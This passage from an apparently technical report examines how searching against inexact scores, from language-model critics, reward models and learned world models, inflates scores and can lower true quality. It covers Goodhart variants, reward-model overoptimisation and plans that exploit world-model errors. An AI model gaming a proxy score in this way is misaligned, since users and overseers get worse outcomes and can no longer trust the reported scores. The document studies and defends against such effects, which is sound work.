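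*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes the alternative, in which a language model proposes a plan and a set of critics examines it. Hard critics check correctness, such as whether the actions are possible, the times are consistent and the resources suffice. Soft critics, which can be language models, judge matters such as style and the user's preferences. A controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the loop returns a plan only when all the hard critics accept it.

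If the hard critics are sound, meaning they never accept an incorrect plan, the system is sound too. In the formula, g is zero, so every returned plan is valid even if valid drafts are rare. The loop still returns nothing unless the language model drafts a valid plan. Given up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL on problems it had failed at the first attempt, GPT-4 solved 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in Logistics, but only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld.

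The framework can also handle tasks that nobody has written in PDDL. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024) applies it to the TravelPlanner benchmark by turning each constraint, such as the budget, into a separate critic. The loop runs until the plan satisfies every critic, up to a limit of ten rounds. Kambhampati and colleagues report a success rate about six times that of the baselines, which was 0.7% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Language models also wrote working code for several of the critics and translated free-form itineraries into a format the critics could read.

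### Checking one action at a time

A later study challenges the claim that language models cannot usefully check their own plans. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, mainly used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024. Their critique prompt contains the PDDL description of the domain and tells the model to do the following for every action in the plan:

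1. Look up the action's preconditions.
2. Check whether they hold in the current state.
3. Apply the action and write out the new state.

The model follows the same procedure as a validator, but in text. If it judges the plan wrong, it drafts another using the failed plans and critiques as context, for up to ten rounds. In one published example, the model rejects a plan because the ninth action picks up a block with another block on top of it. After two more failed drafts, it accepts a valid plan that ends by lifting a block and putting it straight back. The verdict is correct, although the states the model writes out contain contradictions, including a block listed as both clear and not clear.

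| Accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro | First draft | Self-critique | Validator in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% |
| Same, majority of five critiques | 49.8% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3 to 7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Logistics, hard | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Mini-grid (moving through rooms with keys) | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% |
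| Mini-grid, hard | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% |

The gap between self-critique and the external validator, which serves as the oracle, is small on easy problems and larger on some others. It is 13 percentage points on problems with up to seven blocks. On the hard Mini-grid problems, self-critique achieves less than a third of the improvement that a validator does.

Bohnet and colleagues then removed parts of the critique prompt one after another, using 1,000 Blocksworld problems with three to seven blocks. First drafts were correct 55% to 57% of the time throughout.

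| Critique prompt | Final accuracy | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples, five votes | 84.6% | 14.0 |
| Worked examples, one vote | 79.7% | 6.3 |
| No examples | 79.5% | 6.1 |
| Also no domain description | 74.4% | 5.8 |
| Also no three-step procedure | 64.0% | 4.1 |
| Also no instruction to verify each action | 57.5% | 3.4 |

The last version still asks the model to reason step by step but gains almost nothing. The model soon accepts a plan whether or not it is valid, so it averages only 1.7 drafts per problem, and 1 − f and g in the formula are nearly equal.

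Voting added about five points here, but it helps only if the critiques contain different mistakes. Iyengar reports that a third of wrong answers on MATH-500 passed at least six of eight language-model judges, and shows that a majority vote can lower accuracy when most judges share an error. *Checking the Checkers* cites an estimate that nine leading models' votes are equivalent to only about two independent votes.

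### Why the results differ

Differences in prompt wording explain part of the disagreement. Bohnet and colleagues tested this by rerunning the prompt templates from Stechly and colleagues on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which changed the wording but kept the same model.

| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | First draft | After self-critique |
|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 18.5% | 19.2% |
| Plain English, step-by-step reasoning | 20.3% | 29.7% |
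| PDDL | 40.3% | 47.3% |
| PDDL, step-by-step reasoning | 39.2% | 65.0% |

With the older prompts, the gain ranges from less than one point to 26 points. The newer critique prompt, together with 16 worked examples for drafting plans, brought a gain of 36 points.

Results also depend on the model. With the newer method, GPT-4o's score rose from 42.8% to 64.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68.0% to 89.5%. Gemma 2 27B, a much smaller model, improved slightly in Logistics and not at all in Blocksworld. Step-by-step checking had also given Stechly and colleagues mixed results with GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 3% to 32% in the Game of 24, close to the 38% reached with a validator, but fell from 55% to 53% in Blocksworld.

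These differences in model and prompt affect the loop by changing how often the critic makes each kind of error. GPT-4 rejected almost every valid solution in graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld. Gemini rarely rejected a valid plan, so revision seldom spoiled one, and most of its errors were false acceptances. If the redrafts had been independent, a rise from 49.8% to 89.3% would mean that Gemini was about eight times as likely to accept a valid plan as an invalid one, compared with about twice as likely for GPT-4 in Blocksworld. The true ratio for Gemini is probably lower, since it could also learn from its critiques.

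The general claim that language models cannot improve plans by self-critique is therefore wrong, at least for capable models with a careful procedure. There is still a strong case for using a validator where one exists, because the step-by-step critique works best with a formal description of the domain, and anyone who has that description can give it to VAL instead. Bohnet and colleagues reply that a perfect check is unavailable for most planning tasks of interest. Their critic still helped without the formal description, reaching 74.4%, but they tested it on Blocksworld, whose rules are simple and probably familiar to the model.

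### Repairing the fault that a validator finds

Newer work also trains models to use a validator's feedback. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Goal-Directed Reasoning with Critique-Centric Refinement for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, trained one language model to draft plans and another to repair them, both based on the small model Qwen3.5-9B. The critique comes from a program that runs VAL and traces each failure to one of three causes:

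- No action supplies a condition that a later action or the goal needs.
- An action supplies the condition too late, for example when the plan stacks a block before picking it up.
- Another action undoes the condition before the plan needs it.

On 480 problems from eight domains, the share solved rose from 81.67% for the first draft to 85.21%, 88.33% and 90.83% over three rounds of repair. This is evidence for external validation, despite the word "critique" in the paper's title. The same base model solved 34.8% when it criticised itself without special training, compared with 32.9% in a single attempt with step-by-step reasoning.

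The form of the revision also made some difference. With comparable feedback, local repairs gained 9.2 points over three rounds, while rewriting the whole action sequence gained 6.7. Rewriting gained more in the first round but then levelled off. Detailed criticism may therefore be more useful to a model that has learned to act on it than it was to GPT-4.

The final accuracy of 90.83% is close to the 89.3% that Gemini reached by self-critique on easier problems, but the two methods fail differently. A loop with a validator can report that it has found no valid plan. Most of Gemini's failures were invalid plans that had passed its self-critique, so a user would discover the error only when carrying them out.

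### Valid according to the description

A validator can certify a plan only against the written description of the domain and the goal. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a plan that passes VAL as guaranteed correct "by its model". If the description of Blocksworld omits the fact that one block is too heavy for the robot arm, VAL will accept a plan to lift it. In the terms of this report, the score U is 1, the outcome value V is 0 and the scoring error X is 1. The loop stops once VAL accepts the plan, so allowing more search won't help.

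The goal can be wrong too. Suppose a user wants A on B and B on C, but the language model that translates the request into PDDL writes down only the first condition. A plan that puts A on B and leaves B on the table will then pass, because the validator checks it against the PDDL and not against the user's request. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for checking AI agents, reports that PDDL written by language models is usually well formed, but that only 24.8% to 34.2% of it had the right meaning on the Planetarium benchmark. Newer models may translate more accurately.

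In LLM-Modulo, people do this work. Domain experts review the action descriptions once for each domain, and users help complete the goal specification for each problem. Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of the loop itself because having them check every draft would take too much of their time.

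## Why selecting for a high score inflates it

Most plans get a numerical score rather than a validator's verdict, and few of these scores are exact. Even if an evaluator's errors average zero across all plans, the top-scoring plan will tend to be overrated, because a plan is more likely to come top when the error is in its favor.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. In its simplest example, three alternatives all have a true value of 0. Each estimate has an independent error drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. Any single estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. Someone who picks the alternative with the highest estimate will therefore overestimate its value by 0.85 on average.

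The disappointment shrinks when the true values differ, because the chosen alternative is then often the best one. With true values one unit apart, the best alternative is chosen 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54. Even with gaps of two units, where the best alternative is chosen 92% of the time, the expected disappointment is 0.21. The original paper printed 0.22 and 0.05 for these two cases, but Smith and Winkler (2007) found an error in their simulation and published a correction.

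### When the errors follow a bell curve

To see how much of a high score is real, suppose that V and X vary independently from plan to plan, that both follow normal distributions and that both average 0. Among plans with a score of u, the average outcome value is

E[V | U = u] = u × var(V) / (var(V) + var(X))

where var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between plans. If V and X both have a variance of 1, the fraction is one half. In that case V and X are interchangeable, so on average each must account for half of any score.

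Now a proposer writes ten independent plans and keeps the one with the highest score. The scores have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the plan it keeps scores 1.41 × 1.54 ≈ 2.18 on average. Half of that, 1.09, is outcome value.

| Plans drawn (N) | Score of the best (U) | Its outcome value (V) | Its scoring error (X) |
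|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

The overstatement grows with N, but so does the outcome value. Going from 10 to 100 plans raises the outcome value by about 0.7, and going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by only another 0.5. With errors of this kind, the user should expect less from the chosen plan but still choose it.

The choice can change if the evaluator scores some plans less accurately than others. Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods before comparing them, which in this model means multiplying each score by its own fraction. Suppose plan A scores 3 with an error variance of 1, and plan B scores 4 with an error variance of 4. The adjusted scores are 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and 4 × 1/5 = 0.8, so A is the better choice. The adjustment requires knowing how much the true values vary. A statistician's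 blog post, *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), points out that Smith and Winkler used a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, a type of model that can estimate this variation from the whole set of scores.

### One defective plan in a thousand

The result changes if a few plans get large, undeserved scores. Suppose 999 in every 1,000 plans behave as before, but a bug adds 10 points to the other plan's ordinary score, and that plan is worth −5. For example, an itinerary might include a flight with no listed price, which the budget check counts as free.

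For N = 100, the expected outcome value follows in four steps:

1. The chance that none of the 100 plans is defective is 0.999^100, or 0.905.
2. In that case the best plan is worth 1.77, as in the table above.
3. Otherwise a defective plan almost certainly wins, because ordinary plans very rarely score anywhere near 10. The result is −5.
4. The average is 0.905 × 1.77 + 0.095 × (−5) = 1.13.

| Plans drawn (N) | Chance of a defective plan | Average top score | Value if none is defective | Expected value |
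|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 2.3 | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| 30 | 3.0% | 3.1 | 1.44 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.2 | 1.77 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.3 | 2.29 | −2.3 |

The expected value peaks at about 1.27, at a little above 40 plans, and then falls. This is overoptimisation, and it can't be detected from the average top score, which rises in every row. Checking the evaluator beforehand may not help much either, because someone who compares scores with real outcomes for 100 randomly chosen plans has a 90% chance of seeing no defective plan.

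### How rare the large errors are

Whether selection eventually fails depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Suppose V lies between 0 and 1, X is independent of V, and the loop keeps only plans that score at least 100. A plan with V = 0 needs an error of 100, while a plan with V = 1 needs only 99. The advantage of the better plan is therefore the ratio between the chances of those two errors:

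- If X is normal with a standard deviation of 1, an error of at least 99 is about 10^43 times as likely as one of at least 100. Nearly all the plans that pass are excellent.
- If X has an exponential tail, in which each extra point divides the chance by 2.7, the better plan is 2.7 times as likely to pass. The advantage is the same at a threshold of 1,000.
- If X has a power-law tail, in which the chance of an error above x shrinks like 1/x^2.5, the better plan is only 2.5% more likely to pass. At higher thresholds the advantage disappears.

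More generally, when V and X are independent and the tail of X is lighter than exponential, stricter selection pushes the average outcome value towards the highest value any plan can have. When X has a heavy tail and V has a sufficiently lighter one, the average eventually falls back to that of unselected plans as selection gets stricter.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) work through several such cases in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. When V is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors are exponential, the average outcome value rises to a plateau. They call this weak Goodhart, because further selection is useless but harmless. With power-law errors, the average rises at first and then drops sharply, which they call strong Goodhart. The drop occurs even when the standard deviation of the errors is only 1/256 of that of the outcome values.

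A high correlation between score and outcome therefore offers little protection. Under El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule for heavy-tailed errors, selecting less than the top 49% of candidates can be counterproductive when the correlation is 0.9. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, use slightly different definitions and add a milder category:

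| Category | Average outcome value under ever stricter selection |
|---|---|
| Benign | Approaches its maximum, although score and value become uncorrelated among the plans that pass |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of the maximum |
| Strong | Approaches its minimum |

The case with two normal distributions is benign. The plans that pass have similar scores, so the differences between them carry little information, but the plans are still very good on average. The power-law case counts as strong in the 2024 paper, because selection becomes harmful, but as weak in the 2025 paper, because the average quality of selected plans falls no lower than that of unselected plans.

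Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude from these theorems that developers of general-purpose AI cannot write down V, so they cannot know the tail of X or find the breaking point in advance. They consider strong Goodhart a plausible default and call for a limit on optimisation, but acknowledge that the proofs cover only specific families of distributions. A narrower planning task may also allow a held-out test of the plans a loop has found, which can show that the loop has passed the breaking point even though nobody could predict it.

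### When the error depends on the plan

Independence is a strong assumption. An evaluator may be accurate on familiar plans and erratic on strange ones, or a bad plan may be easier to dress up than a good one. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption for the case in which V and X are jointly normal, meaning that every weighted sum of the two is also normal. If cov is their covariance, which is negative when bad plans tend to get the more flattering errors, the average outcome value of plans scoring above a high threshold m is approximately

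m × (var(V) + cov) / (var(V) + var(X) + 2 × cov)

Majka and El-Mhamdi require V to have a larger variance than X, which guarantees that the fraction is positive and that selection keeps raising V. Without that condition, the fraction can be negative. For example, if V has variance 1, X has variance 4, and their covariance is −1.5, the fraction is −0.5/2 = −0.25, so each extra point of score lowers the expected outcome value by a quarter of a point.

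Selection can be unsafe even when the errors average zero and have light tails at every level of V. For example, suppose V is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evaluator is exact except on plans with V between −1 and 0, where it adds a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4.

| Lowest score accepted | Average outcome value |
|---|---|
| No limit | 0 |
| 1 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.64 |
| 3 | −0.07 |
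| 4 | −0.33 |

At higher thresholds the average stays negative and slowly approaches 0, the average value of a plan picked at random. A plan worth 4 turns up about three times in 100,000, while a slightly below-average plan with an error large enough to lift its score to 4 is nearly 150 times as common. If the inexact band runs from −1 to 1 instead, the average approaches 1, but it still doesn't keep rising with the score.

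A worse evaluator would be safer here. If it added errors from the same distribution to every plan, V and X would be independent and the average outcome value would be one fifth of the score, however high the score. Excellent plans would then get lucky errors too and keep their lead. The theorem for independent errors requires the same error distribution at every V. The theorem for joint normality lets the average error change with V but requires a constant spread. The counterexample violates both conditions because the spread depends on V.

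When errors are heavy-tailed and their distribution depends on V, tighter selection can lower the average outcome value without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case, in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every V, but the tail is thicker for worse plans.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a less contrived case, a recommender system with one adjustable setting. The evaluator knows the users' tastes but underestimates how much past recommendations change them. Across 100,000 random settings, score and outcome value correlated at 0.8. The setting with the highest score, 61,099, had an outcome value of only 986, while the best available setting had a value of 56,539. They don't regard this as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that the highest-scoring candidate can be very poor even when score and value correlate well across all candidates.

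### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The defective itinerary and the lucky itinerary have inflated scores for different reasons. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which the table illustrates with planning examples.

| Variant | Mechanism | Example in plan refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for the score also selects for noise | A loop keeps a training script because a lucky random seed lowered its loss |
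| Extremal | The score tracks the outcome for ordinary plans but not for extreme ones | An itinerary gains points for each sight, until the traveller has ten minutes at each of 20 museums |
| Causal | A revision raises the score without affecting what made the score informative | Careful teams write long risk registers and tend to succeed, so the loop adds a long risk register to a careless plan |
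| Adversarial | Someone else with different goals responds to the score | A planner chooses suppliers by their promised delivery times, so suppliers start promising the impossible |

Any inexact score produces regressional Goodhart, but in the normal model this only makes the winner less good than it looks. The defective plan in the numerical example is a case of extremal Goodhart, because the usual relationship between score and value no longer holds among the highest scores.

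The first two variants can arise from selection among a fixed set of plans alone. Causal Goodhart requires an intervention, and every revision in a refinement loop is one. Wahi's example from the start of the report, in which a prompt copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, is a case of causal Goodhart. Good explanations may have tended to use those words, but adding them didn't make the explanations better.

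### Curves from reward models

Researchers long had few measurements of overoptimisation because comparing scores with human judgements is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a cheaper method. Its evidence comes from answers to text prompts rather than plans, and from models of the GPT-3 generation.

Gao and colleagues used reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. One large reward model, the gold model, labelled pairs of answers in place of people. Smaller reward models, the proxies, learned from those labels. The proxy's rating is U, and the gold model's rating is V. Gao and colleagues then selected for U in two ways. Best-of-n keeps whichever of n independent answers the proxy rates highest. Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts the answering model to make high-scoring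 answers more likely.

They measured search pressure by how far the distribution of answers had moved from the original model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For best-of-n, the formula is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold rating followed these curves:

- Best-of-n: V = d × (α − β × d)
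- Reinforcement learning: V = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constant α sets the initial gain, and β determines how soon the curve bends down. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, V peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to about 150 answers. V falls to 0.95 at 1,000 answers and 0.66 at 60,000.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so heavy optimization against them hurt V less. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to extremal Goodhart, one of the four variants, because independent normal noise alone would never make V fall. They didn't expect adversarial Goodhart, since their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

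In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how the height of the peak depends on the proxy's training data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold rating achievable grows roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since 500 times as much data raises √(ln M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

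Aouad and colleagues also derive the square root from a simple model, in which a chooser picks among independent normal draws after seeing noisy comparisons between them. For the smallest proxy, the square-root formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks and plain ln M explained 99.0%, which barely distinguishes the two. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies, though the experiment used a model in place of people.

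### Overestimation in beam search

The optimizer's curse can also arise at every step of building a solution. Beam search with a width of k extends each of k partial solutions in k ways, scores all k² candidates and keeps the k with the highest scores. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, studied beam search on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. The candidates were reasoning steps, which a search can extend much like the actions of a plan.

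Their model of one selection step has a single right candidate among n. Its true quality exceeds that of the others by Δ, and every score has a normal error with a standard deviation of σ. The best of the n − 1 wrong candidates gets a boost of about σ × √(2 ln(n − 1)) simply from being the luckiest of many, while the right candidate gets no boost on average. The boost equals the quality gap at

n = 1 + exp(Δ² / (2σ²))

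This is between two and three candidates if the gap is as large as the typical error, about eight if the gap is twice the typical error, and about 91 if it is three times the typical error. A more accurate scorer therefore allows much more search.

Dalal and colleagues call this number the maximum useful pool and expect search beyond it to lower performance. The formula marks the point at which the luckiest wrong candidate typically outscores the right one. In their model, all candidates have equally noisy scores, so the right one still wins more often than it would in a random draw, whatever the value of n. The model therefore doesn't prove that performance falls beyond this point, and evidence of a fall has to come from the experiments.

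Dalal and colleagues compared two scorers: the language model's own confidence, measured by how predictable the text was to it, and a separate model trained to judge whether each step is correct. All the models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Share of questions answered correctly | Width 1 (no selection) | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own confidence: Qwen | 71.3% | 71.1% | 71.2% | 71.4% |
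| Own confidence: Llama | 59.7% | 58.4% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| Own confidence: Mistral | 42.4% | 42.0% | 41.0% | 38.5% |
| Trained scorer: Qwen | 71.7% | 73.8% | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| Trained scorer: Llama | 59.2% | 63.4% | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| Trained scorer: Mistral | 42.3% | 50.8% | 47.9% | 51.2% |

All three models did better at width 4 than without selection when the trained scorer was used. When their own confidence was the score, none improved meaningfully and two got worse. The declines are less certain than the difference between the scorers, because the standard errors at width 4 are 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral. If the declines are real, equal noise across candidates is not enough to explain them. Confidence may systematically favour fluent but wrong steps, which would make the error depend on the candidate.

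In Mistral's biology answers, the two best candidates scored less than 0.1 apart in 44% of 2,770 selections. In one case, the search discarded the right path for a wrong one that scored 0.009 higher. Dalal and colleagues suggest checking these margins in a small trial before widening a search, since consistently tiny margins mean the scorer barely distinguishes between the candidates.

### Where the defect lies

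In the example with one defective plan in 1,000, every new plan has the same small chance of being defective. A defect could also be common from the start. Wahi compares the two situations in an exact calculation with five possible outputs, which can be read as five plans:

| Plan | Chance of being drafted | Outcome value | Score from evaluator A | Score from evaluator B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
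| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Evaluator A overrates the two rarest plans, and evaluator B overrates the commonest. Plan c is the best, and both evaluators rate it about right. The expected outcome value of the best-scoring draft follows from the table:

| Drafts | With evaluator A | With evaluator B |
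|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

With evaluator A, search helps until plans d and e start to appear, which produces the familiar rise and fall in plan quality. With evaluator B, choosing between even two drafts is worse than taking the first, because plan a is so common and beats everything else.

Wahi also calculates results for two other ways of optimising. The first, which represents flexible training, can shift probability freely among the five plans. It behaves much like best-of-n, peaking at 0.67 with evaluator A and getting worse from the start with evaluator B. The second, which represents adjusting a prompt, can shift probability only along one fixed direction and only up to a limit. It ends at 0.60 with evaluator A, because it can't concentrate on plan e, and at 0.04 with evaluator B. Restricting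 the search therefore protects against evaluator A's distant defect but not evaluator B's nearby one.

Distance from the starting point is therefore an unreliable guide to risk. In another of Wahi's examples, three worthless outputs are equally likely at first, and the evaluator gives one of them a full point. Shifting probability away from that output reduces the average scoring error from 0.33 to 0.15, at a KL divergence of 0.28 from the starting point. Shifting probability towards it raises the error to 0.40 at a divergence of only 0.013.

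Unlike all these calculations, a refinement loop has a starting point that moves, because it revises the last plan it kept. Gao and colleagues saw a similar difference between their two methods. In best-of-n, the KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of answers. In reinforcement learning, where each step builds on the one before, it grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

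Revising a plan in small steps can produce a defect that would almost never appear in a fresh draft. Suppose an evaluator raises a project plan's score for each of ten possible review meetings it includes, but holding all ten leaves no time for the work. If each meeting appears in a fresh draft with a probability of one in ten, independently of the others, only one draft in 10 billion will contain all ten. A loop that adds a missing meeting once every ten revisions on average, and keeps each one because it raises the score, will reach the useless plan after about 100 revisions.

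The opposite can also happen. If every route from the current plan to a defect passes through lower-scoring plans, hill-climbing never reaches the defect, while independent drafts eventually would. Getting stuck at a local optimum can then protect the user. Random steps or simulated annealing, which help a stuck search when the score is accurate, would remove that protection.

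## Planning inside an inaccurate model of the world

A robot that plans its movements has to score actions before taking them. If nobody has written down rules for how its surroundings behave, engineers can train a neural network, known as a world model, to predict what each action will do. The planner then scores a plan by simulating it in the network. The network's errors affect the score, so a search for high-scoring plans also favours plans whose scores those errors inflate. The evidence here concerns sequences of physical actions for simulated robots.

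### How the search works

Many recent world models work from images. An encoder turns a camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and a predictor calculates the next latent state from the current one and an action. The user supplies a picture of the goal. Simulating a plan gives the predicted distance between the final latent state and the latent state of the goal picture, and executing the plan gives the true distance. Smaller distances are better, so U is minus the predicted distance, V is minus the true distance, and the scoring error X is the true distance minus the predicted distance.

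A common way to search for a cheap plan is the cross-entropy method (CEM). Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran it as follows:

1. Choose a normal distribution, with a mean and a spread, for every action in the plan.
2. Draw 300 action sequences from these distributions.
3. Simulate each sequence in the world model and calculate its predicted cost.
4. Keep the 30 cheapest sequences.
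5. Refit the distributions, so that their means and spreads match those of the 30 survivors.
6. Go back to step 2. After 30 iterations, return the mean sequence as the plan.

A close relative, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), gives cheaper sequences more weight in the refit instead of treating all survivors equally.

Gradient-based planning uses a neural network's gradient to improve a plan. The planner simulates one action sequence, calculates how the predicted cost would change if each action changed slightly, adjusts all the actions to lower the cost, and repeats. Each adjustment needs one simulation instead of 300. The planner can stop at a local optimum, and it follows the gradient even into situations that the training data never covered.

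### Predicted cost falls while true cost rises

In the first iterations of CEM, most candidates are far from the goal, and the differences between them are large compared with the model's errors. Later, nearly all candidates end close to the goal in the simulation, and the real differences between them are smaller, so the model's errors increasingly determine which candidates survive. CEM then draws the next 300 around the survivors. Tian and colleagues measured this shift on a navigation task called Wall. On average, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs at iteration 10, compared with 44% at iteration 20.

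Some of the resulting plans are physically absurd. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021), Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues used CEM with models trained on recordings of five simulated bodies. For a humanoid, the search found actions that the model predicted would make it float in mid-air. In a task where a cup has to catch a ball on a string, the planner tried to push the ball through the bottom of the cup. The model predicted collisions between the ball and the cup for ordinary action sequences, but the search found a sequence for which it predicted none. When the exact simulator replaced the learned model, the same planner rarely overestimated its reward.

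An earlier paper that Tian and colleagues cite, *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney and colleagues, 2019), shows a case in which the true return fell over successive planning iterations while the predicted return stayed high.

To find out how often this happens, Tian and colleagues ran each planner once per problem in three publicly released world models (DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM) and executed its plan after every iteration. In Wall and TwoRoom, an agent must pass through a door between two rooms, and in Cube, a robot arm moves a cube. On these three tasks, with plans of 25 actions, CEM lowered the predicted cost by a factor of 30 to 200, but the true cost reached its minimum early and then rose. On Wall, the share of problems solved peaked at 56% after 11 iterations and fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60.

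Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when executed. The name comes from adversarial examples, inputs that someone has optimised until an image classifier confidently mislabels them. A planner's adversarial rate is the share of the problems it solved at some iteration that its final plan fails to solve. On Wall, CEM found a working plan at some iteration for 122 of 148 problems, but its final plan failed on 64 of those 122, or 52%.

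| Task | World model | Adversarial rate, CEM | Adversarial rate, MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | 52% | 68% |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | 14% | 32% |
| Reacher (moving a jointed arm to a target) | LeWM | 47% | – |
| Cube | LeWM | 16% | 17% |
| PushT (pushing a block into position) | LeWM | 8% | – |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | 7% | 7% |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | 6% | – |
| PushT | DINO-WM | 0% | – |
| PointMaze (navigating a maze) | DINO-WM | 0% | – |

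Keeping the best-scoring plan from the whole run would not have helped, because the failing plan had a better predicted score than the working plan it replaced on all 61 Wall problems and all 21 Cube problems where a comparison was possible.

The Wall figures partly reflect a fault in that task's training data. In the images, the agent moves two units for every unit of action, but the stored positions record only one. The model learned both rates and underestimated by half how far an action moves the agent, and the search chose oversized actions that exploited this error. When Tian and colleagues retrained the model on corrected positions, CEM's adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%, and CEM solved 82% of the problems. The model's error on ordinary validation data had looked normal. This fault can't explain the rates on Cube and Reacher, which come from a different model and different data.

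### Reading the actions back from the prediction

The obvious remedy for oversized actions is to clip them to the range found in the training data. On Wall, clipping lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 37%. On Cube, the rate stayed at 16% because only 3% of the actions had been out of range. The search had found combinations of in-range actions that the model mispredicts. On TwoRoom, clipping lowered the adversarial rate from 7% to 1% but also lowered the share of problems solved.

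Tian and colleagues also tried to detect adversarial plans from the predicted outcome, for example by measuring how far the predicted final state was from anything in the training data. None of these measures worked well. Given one failing plan and one working plan, the best measure would identify the failing one 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The search had already selected plans whose predicted endings looked like successes.

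Their solution, the round-trip check, tests whether the plan's actions match the movement that the model predicts:

1. Train a small network on recorded data to estimate, from two successive latent states, the total action that took place between them.
2. For each candidate plan, apply this network to the successive states that the world model predicts.
3. Compare the estimated total with the total that the plan actually contains, square the difference and average over the plan.
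4. Add this mismatch, multiplied by a weight, to the predicted cost.

Suppose a plan calls for a total push of 10 to the right, but the predicted states move only as far as a push of 5 normally would. The small network estimates a push of 5, so the mismatch is (10 − 5)² = 25.

The check compares totals because these world models predict only one state for every five actions. Pushes of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 can lead to the same place as pushes of 3, 0, 0, 1 and 1, so nobody could recover the individual pushes from the states before and after. On TwoRoom, the network's estimates explained 96% of the variation in the totals. A network that estimated the individual actions did no better than always guessing their average.

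The penalty doesn't have to identify every bad plan. If an adversarial plan has a predicted cost of 0.1 and a working plan has 0.3, the planner chooses the working plan as long as the adversarial plan's penalty is larger by more than 0.2.

| Problems solved | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, best single iteration | 56% | 68% | 80% |
| CEM, final plan | 39% | 64% | 77% |
| CEM with clipped actions | 52% | 61% | 70% |
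| CEM with the round-trip check | 76% | 79% | 81% |

The check cut the adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 10% without any correction to the faulty data. It added 0.2% to the planning time on Wall and 3.1% on Cube. More search without the check did not significantly improve results. CEM solved 45% on Wall and 59% on Cube with three times as many candidates per iteration.

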